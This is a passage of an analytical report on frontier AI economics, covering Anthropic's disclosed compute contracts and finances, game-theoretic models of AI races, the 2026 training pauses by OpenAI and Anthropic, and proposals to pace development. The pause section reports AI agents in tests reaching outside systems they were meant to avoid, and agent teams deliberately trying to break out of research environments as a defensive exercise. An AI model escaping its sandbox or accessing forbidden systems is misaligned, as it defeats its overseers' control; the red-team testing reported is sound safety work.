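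Stricter rules wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI's competitors. If Texas stopped issuing permits, a finished campus like Abilene would be harder to copy, and companies with working sites would gain an advantage over those without them. The rules would then do more to keep new entrants out than an announcement could.

Two days after the election, OpenAI also published commitments that could make its future announcements more informative. It promised to largely stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials, which would make its plans more visible. Shapero reported in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* that it also promised financial assurances in case it reduces or cancels a project. If a company has to pay when it abandons a site, it risks losing money by announcing one it may not build. But the promises apply to campuses that OpenAI owns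 and operates itself, and its partners own much of the infrastructure it uses.

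## Anthropic's contracts: buying computing power ahead of demand

Anthropic owns almost no data centres and has run Claude mostly on chips that belong to Amazon, Google and, since May 2026, SpaceX. When it went public, it disclosed its computing commitments in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and in amendments filed on 2 and 10 November. OpenAI still keeps such commitments private.

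### Planning for tenfold growth

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. By early 2025, it had therefore ordered most of the chips it was using in early 2026. Its revenue at the time of those orders was less than $1 billion a quarter, or 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.

Anthropic's orders grew quickly in the autumn of 2025. In October it agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, which were to provide more than a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2026, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία δεκάδων δισεκατομμυρίων μεταξύ Anthropic και Google για υποδομή ΤΝ* (2025). In November it agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft, as tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reports. These were large orders for a company whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, but they still fell short of demand.

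In early 2026, Dario Amodei described 80-fold annualised growth in revenue and usage, which means that both roughly tripled in one quarter. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, or a factor of 1.8 a quarter. Revenue in the company's accounts rose from about $2.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a factor of 5.6 in half a year. At the planned rate, it would have grown by a factor of 3.2.

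The next table shows how costs changed. It combines quarterly results from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the second-quarter computing bill from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and nine-month totals from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The remaining figures follow from these by subtraction and division.

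| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic wants investors to watch revenue per dollar of compute, shown in the third row. A high figure partly reflects how much the company underestimated demand, rather than efficiency alone. Its capacity was largely fixed in advance, so when more customers came than it expected, revenue rose faster than computing costs.

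Anthropic's caution raised its costs in the third quarter. It spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, and CNN Chile lists this spending as the main reason for the quarter's operating loss. SpaceX received about the same amount that quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, so the SpaceX lease probably accounts for most of the spending.

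The newsvendor calculation from the discussion of Meta and Google shows why Anthropic then began to buy so much computing power. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. Serving cost about 15 cents. Each dollar of serving capacity that Anthropic lacked therefore cost it about $4.50 in lost profit, while each idle dollar of capacity would have cost $1. On those numbers, Anthropic should plan for the 82nd percentile of its demand forecast, since 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 1) ≈ 0.82. The true percentile is probably lower, because margins earned during a shortage won't last once everyone has more chips.

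Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026. The company has since agreed to about $245 billion in new minimum commitments, including leases. The new contracts include up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon over ten years and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and the chip company Broadcom, starting in 2027, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. OpenAI estimates that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

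### Most of the computing went to research

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Only $2.4 billion of that went on serving paying customers. The company doesn't publish a full breakdown of the rest, so Tom's Hardware estimated it:

| Use of computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic's accounts |
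| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | journalists' estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | journalists' estimate |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic's accounts |

Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing bill on serving customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and at least 66% on research, training and internal use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of computing for research at $9.7 billion, but this can't be right because it exceeds Anthropic's total spending on computing. The figure may be the whole research budget, including salaries.

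The split is striking because Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeded its available computing power. It runs its chips as one shared pool, so it could have given customers more of them. Each dollar spent on serving customers came with $6.84 of revenue. If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its research computing to customers and earned the same rate, its revenue over six months would have been $4.1 billion, or 25%, higher.

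Anthropic actually gave up less than that. It presumably served its highest-paying customers first, and it needs some spare chips for busy hours, which researchers can use at other times. "Internal use" also covers work that most companies would count as ordinary operations, including the computing power Claude uses to write code. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. But even if the extra chips would have earned only a quarter of the average rate, Anthropic gave up about $1 billion in revenue to keep that tenth for research.

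Anthropic seems to have bought computing power ahead of demand because it expects to lose customers if its models fall behind. Its third-quarter results give some support to this. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47%, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period of problems with model quality. He writes that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's new model Astra impressed them. He adds that the season may also have reduced usage, and a chip shortage would slow growth too, so the results don't show how much each cause mattered.

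thezvi interprets Anthropic's central business plan as using Claude to do the research that improves Claude, and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If that is the plan, research takes priority over serving customers, even when they are waiting. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development in 2025, which also suggests that these developers buy computing power at least as much to improve the next model as to sell the current one.

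### Owing money for unused chips

Most of Anthropic's largest contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that it owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Its contract with Amazon sets the minimum at $110 billion by April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that a "true-up" clause requires Anthropic to pay Amazon any shortfall. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by the end of the contract, it would owe another $30 billion for services it hadn't used. It can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

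The October filing had similar minimums of $114.5 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Other suppliers gave Anthropic more ways out, as Tom's Hardware's list of the contracts shows:

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | about $161.2 billion | five years after each lease starts | Only on default |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google is in breach |
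| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon is in breach |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft is in breach, or for capacity it does not deliver |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | If Nscale delivers late, performs badly or is in breach |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | 2034 | If Lambda is late or in breach; $34.9 billion also depends on its securing a building |
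| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD | over $20 billion expected | no end date listed | No fixed amount; only if AMD is in breach |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion, estimated | deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery |

The first four suppliers account for about $431 billion. Anthropic would owe nearly all of this even if people stopped using Claude, provided the suppliers met their obligations. The $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, is almost as firmly committed once they deliver.

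A minimum can also be far below what Anthropic expects to pay. Amazon agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts. On the costs used earlier for the large builders, a supplier needs roughly $10 billion a year to cover each gigawatt, so the minimum of $11 billion a year would pay for little more than one. Amazon's own Trainium chips probably cost less than those figures assume, and the capacity will arrive gradually, but Anthropic would still have to pay well over $110 billion if it used all 5 gigawatts.

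Take-or-pay terms make capacity a sunk cost. Until Anthropic reaches its minimum with Amazon, it saves nothing by leaving a chip idle, so if demand fell, it would do better to cut its prices or start another training run. Suppliers can predict Anthropic's payments for a decade, which makes it easier for them to finance the sites.

### From $518 billion to $900.9 billion

Journalists have published several totals for Anthropic's commitments. These differ by almost $400 billion, partly because the commitments grew over six weeks and partly because journalists counted different things.

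| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Contracts with six partners, from a confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, and $125–150 billion starting from 2028 to 2031 |
| $782–807 billion | 26 October | Journalists' sum of every contract that the S-1 names with an amount |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases |
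| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

The lowest figure, $518 billion, comes from a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). It includes $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. All but the SpaceX and AMD amounts make up the 80% that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

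Tom's Hardware's sum is $264 billion to $289 billion higher. About $53 billion of the difference comes from larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google, and $86 billion from Nscale and Lambda, which were not among the six partners. The rest is the estimate for TPUs to be delivered from 2028 onwards.

Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion can't cover everything in the S-1, since the contracts named there add up to much more. Her date of 31 December 2025 for the $417 billion is also hard to believe. Anthropic's purchase minimums were $55 billion on that date, and adding the whole Broadcom lease would bring the total to only $216 billion.

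Anthropic left its total blank in October and filled it in a week later as $895.4 billion, which covers payments until 2045. The contracts Tom's Hardware lists end by 2036, so the total also includes some much longer leases, probably for buildings. By 10 November the total had grown by $5.5 billion.

The last figure is the best measure of Anthropic's total commitments, but it is not the same as debt. It includes the SpaceX lease, most of which Anthropic can get out of, and payments for chips it hasn't yet received. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

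### How fast revenue has to grow

Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts would cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Spreading each contract evenly over its term, with SpaceX at its full monthly rate, gives about

37 (SpaceX) + 32 (Broadcom) + 16 (Google) + 11 (Amazon) + 7 (Microsoft) = 103

The journalists compared this with revenue of $46 billion a year, the second-quarter pace. By the third quarter the pace had risen to $68 billion, so revenue would have to grow by another 52% to equal the cost of these contracts. If Anthropic gave up the SpaceX chips, the yearly cost would fall to $66 billion, slightly less than the third-quarter revenue pace.

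According to the November amendment, Anthropic expected to pay $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion due by September 2027. That leaves $377.7 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or about $116 billion a year.

The company also has staff, partners and marketing to pay for. In the third quarter its costs other than computing ran at about $31 billion a year. The table shows the revenue it would need to break even from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and the steady yearly growth from the third quarter of 2026 that would produce it:

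| Costs other than computing | Average revenue needed | Multiple of the current pace | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | $116 billion | 1.7 | 22% |
| Stay at $31 billion a year | $147 billion | 2.2 | 32% |
| Grow in step with computing | $206 billion | 3.0 | 50% |

These rates look easy to meet for a company whose quarterly revenue had just grown twelvefold in a year. On this evidence, the contracts are much less reckless than their $900 billion total makes them sound.

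There are two reasons to be less comfortable. Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts, so its bill in 2029 will be higher than the one it has disclosed. It has also promised to pay its suppliers for years, while its customers have promised it very little. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn explains. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, 15% of what Anthropic owes its suppliers for the year to September 2027 alone. The company has been offering discounts to customers who accept fixed minimum purchases, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

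If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and other costs at $31 billion, Anthropic would be about $34 billion short in the year to September 2027 and $79 billion short each year after that. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That would cover the shortfall until about the end of 2028. The share sale in November raised at least another $85 billion, enough for roughly one more year. Cancelling the SpaceX lease would cut the shortfall by almost half during the lease's original term.

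Anthropic could therefore survive a long stall, though its shareholders would lose a lot. A fall in prices would be harder to manage because Anthropic would earn less from the same chips. Customers who can leave at any time are in a good position to demand lower prices.

### Suppliers that own shares and sell rival models

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to Mint. It has also agreed to lend up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google had invested at least $3 billion by October 2025. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the November offer price. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Both also joined Google, AMD, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC in buying $26 billion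 of shares alongside the public offering.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic and resell Claude to their cloud customers. Sales through the three clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) identifies this overlap as one of the main things the filing revealed.

As investors, Amazon and Google have few formal powers over Anthropic. Amazon can't own more than 12% of the company, holds non-voting shares, and has neither a board seat nor an observer at board meetings. Google's shares are also non-voting. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors.

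The cloud companies' control over supply matters more. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own need for chips first, and that they could learn about its business from the capacity it orders. The first has apparently already happened. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly treat Anthropic as a competitor and have not been willing to provide all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a draft of the filing. This helps explain why Anthropic turned to SpaceX, even though SpaceX also sells a rival model.

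Yet Amazon would also lose a lot if it gave Anthropic too few chips. It would earn about $43 billion over ten years from the $110 billion contract at its cloud division's recent operating margin of 39%, and its stake in Anthropic is worth more than twice that. Amazon's own models would have to be very successful to make up for a collapse in Anthropic's value. Google's incentives are less clear, because Gemini competes with Claude at the frontier and Google has been short of computing capacity itself.

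Competition authorities have examined these ties and left them in place. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's British revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small for a merger review. Two months later it cleared Google's partnership after concluding that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The Amazon decision is a poor guide to 2026, because Anthropic is now large enough for a review of any new deal if Britain supplies even 1% of its revenue.

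American officials were more worried. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including both of Anthropic's. They warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power, make it costly for those already in partnerships to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. They also noted that developers had to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. The study led to no order against the companies. Anthropic's 2026 warning to its shareholders about what its suppliers might learn closely resembled the staff's.

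The Department of Justice went further in November 2024, when it asked the court in its monopoly case over Google's search engine to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025, citing a risk of unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of new investments. A forced sale would make Anthropic more independent of Google, but it could also cut off money that helps Anthropic compete with Google.

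### Leasing the chips directly

To reduce its dependence on the cloud companies, Anthropic began signing contracts around the end of September 2026 for a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. This may overlap with the Broadcom leases, so the two amounts should not be added. Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its spending and to cost less in the long run.

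The company has also begun to arrange its own electricity. The Financial Times reported that it committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators in late September, though Reuters could not verify this. IBTimes UK notes that the company promised earlier in the year to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but was still working out how to treat capacity it leases in existing ones.

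A group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing some of the chips by lending to a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). It would pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $19 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

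The price of used TPUs therefore matters a lot to both. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies have software that runs on TPUs.

Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its lease payments, in notes that can convert into shares. The interest rate is 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Broadcom could then convert the notes at 15% below the market price. Anthropic would face these worse terms just when it was struggling to pay for its other contracts.

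Leasing directly will make Anthropic less dependent on the cloud companies' decisions about who gets capacity, but it will do less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google. Although Anthropic can run Claude on four families of chips and has spent years on software that moves work between them, Google-designed TPUs account for $401 billion to $426 billion of its named contracts, slightly more than half.

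## The training pauses of 2026: whether competitors can slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI did so again in September. They did this even though both have promised to pay so much for computing power that idle chips are very expensive, and both could lose customers if their models fall behind. Theorists had argued for more than a decade that competitors in this position would find it hard to slow down, even if all of them thought the technology was dangerous.

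### How a rival sets the leader's precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument into a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

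A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.1. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4. Letting A win would give B only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so B will cut its precautions and overtake A. If A chooses 0.6 instead, B has to go below 0.3 to win, and letting A win would give B 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B no longer gains by competing. A therefore settles on 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

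In general, when everyone's capability is public,

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If B improves to 0.7 while A's technology stays the same, A's lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The formulas in the paper also give the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
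|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

At the same level of enmity, extra teams raise the risk in every row, largely because the best two are usually closer in capability. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking, adding teams can lower the risk by making a weak, reckless winner less likely. Lower enmity reduces the risk. Developers might reduce enmity by promising to share very large profits, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to this idea.

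Teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because each then takes the precautions that suit an average race. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

### When waiting pays

The teams in this model choose once and can't react to each other, and only the winner's precautions matter. Both assumptions make restraint look harder than it may be.

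*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a team that skips precautions develops faster but risks a setback that wipes out its own gains. That risk gives even a selfish team some reason to be careful.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at its own rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 40% a year if they race at full speed and by 20% if they move only as fast as safety research. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate of a disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the hazard rate exceeds 20% a year, the difference between the two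 growth rates.

If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Public commitments have the best chance of working in this middle range.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. This seems to contradict the table above, but firms in their model can respond to each other. If a rival can see a firm speed up, the rival can speed up too, so the firm gains little by cheating. But if the firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a large lead before the rival responds.

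Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how much competition might speed up three developers. In his model, a month's delay gives safety research more time but postpones profits. Acting together, the developers would accept another month if it cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.25%, which is the monthly discount rate. A developer acting alone demands a much bigger cut:

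3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

The 3 appears because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The rest comes from commercial competition. A month's head start improves a developer's odds against each of its two rivals by about 7.5%, and the winner gets half of the industry's value.

In this example, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If only one developer kept to the limit, the others would slow down a little and the chance would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction from a common limit.

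These numbers apply to a hypothetical scenario. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers put half of their computing power into research. The result for a single developer is more useful than the percentages because it explains why a company that wants everyone to slow down might still refuse to go first.

A little evidence from people also fits the theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. This was a laboratory game with small stakes, so we can't infer from it how a chief executive will behave.

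### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Both companies acted after AI agents in tests or training reached outside computer systems that they were supposed to stay away from.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

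The September pause was shorter and much broader. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as inference with tools. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had blocked internet access and fixed flaws found in its own tests.

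OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

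Anthropic's pause was narrower. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had for several weeks paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). The word "weeks" implies that the training restarted, but the exact date is unclear.

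Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a commitment that could have required a much larger pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

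The pauses show that a developer can stop some training for a few weeks without a promise from its rivals, but they are weak evidence that it could stop for long. Eleven days is 2% of the 18 months in Gan's racing case, and his common limit would add 51 months.

Each company was also dealing with failures in its own systems, for which it would take the blame. The pauses therefore look more like the private setback in *To regulate or not* than a sacrifice for everyone's safety. The August pauses probably overlapped, so neither company lost much ground to the other. OpenAI began releasing its new model Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing its first pause. Slowing down for six months while a close rival kept training would be a much harder test.

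### Whether the chips stood idle

Anthropic's lease from SpaceX gives a sense of what idle chips cost. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, two weeks cost

$3.1 billion × 12 ÷ 365 × 14 ≈ $1.4 billion

Neither company lost that much on this lease in August. OpenAI isn't a party to it, and SpaceX had not yet delivered all of Anthropic's chips. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. At about $10 billion a year per gigawatt, leaving all of it idle for two weeks would cost roughly $0.7 billion. But OpenAI kept ChatGPT running, and only about half of its computing power went to research and development in 2025. If all of that half had sat idle, the loss would have been under $0.4 billion. Any capacity OpenAI had added by August would raise that figure proportionally.

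Even that is probably too high for the August pause, because most of the chips could be used for other work. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, which is also what serving customers requires. Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and had more demand than it could serve, so it could move chips from paused training to customers and earn money from them. Its take-or-pay contracts strengthen the incentive to do so.

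During the September pause, OpenAI used some of its capacity to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws. Chips are more likely to have sat idle in that pause than in August's, because OpenAI had also stopped much of the evaluation and internal inference that would normally have used them. Still, on the same assumptions, 11 days would cost less than $0.3 billion.

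Spending on new capacity does not seem to have slowed. Anthropic's computing bill rose by more than 75% in the third quarter, which included its pause. OpenAI leased its 10-gigawatt Ohio campus in August, and Oracle kept handing over buildings at Abilene.

A developer that pauses training while its suppliers keep building can make up some of the lost time. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a developer would have about 5% more of it after a two-week pause. A training run that would have taken 100 days would then take about 95, if the developer gives it a proportional share of the new chips, so the model would arrive about nine days late instead of fourteen. Companies that want to slow down for long would have to limit how they use their chips or stop adding more.

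Rivals can't easily check either kind of restraint. Satellite images show whether a site is running but not what its chips are doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown that would last much longer than the pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that summer's incidents suggested that more capable systems could do far more damage. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now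 thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposes three steps and does not ask anyone to halt training. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states, including China.

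The steps fit the theory well. Evaluators inside a company can see what satellites can't, which shortens the time a cheat has to build a hidden lead. But Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips, so he is asking American companies to slow down while their country keeps its lead. The New Indian Express compares this with a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect.

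According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, also called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would require.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei within two days. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, and it did not commit any of them to a particular pace. Letting in evaluators is riskier because they may find something embarrassing.

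Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the plan. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because customers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. ETV Bharat reported that he also pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His argument works for faults that customers notice and suffer from, but it is weaker for a disaster that would hurt everyone, since the developer that caused it would bear only part of the loss. If Meta stays out, a pact among the others also gives it a chance to catch up.

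President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "whoever wins AI, wins". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that each developer has as much to gain from racing as before.

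In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace frontier AI development, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

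Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by then. One is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. A rival might reasonably question the independence of an evaluator paid on those terms.

Amodei's broader defence is that a careful company at the frontier pulls others towards better practices, in a "race to the top". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that its safety practices are not good enough to justify this. The race models support part of this objection, since in them the leader takes fewer precautions when a strong competitor is close behind. But they leave out companies copying each other's safety methods, which Amodei's defence depends on.

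### A safety agreement or a cartel

An agreement among AI developers to slow down might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal *per se*, so a safety justification is unlikely to make it legal. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. A promise to slow down together looks like an output restriction, while joint safety research is much easier to defend if each company sets its own timetable.

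Lawyers disagree about how a court would view a pacing agreement. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have trapped themselves by talking about slowing down instead of safety protocols that would slow releases as a side effect.

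Clubic, which reports both views, also describes a European case against carmakers that worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. They paid about $1 billion in fines. The case is a warning against safety standards that companies agree not to exceed, but it is less relevant to an agreement that limits capability and leaves companies free to compete on safety.

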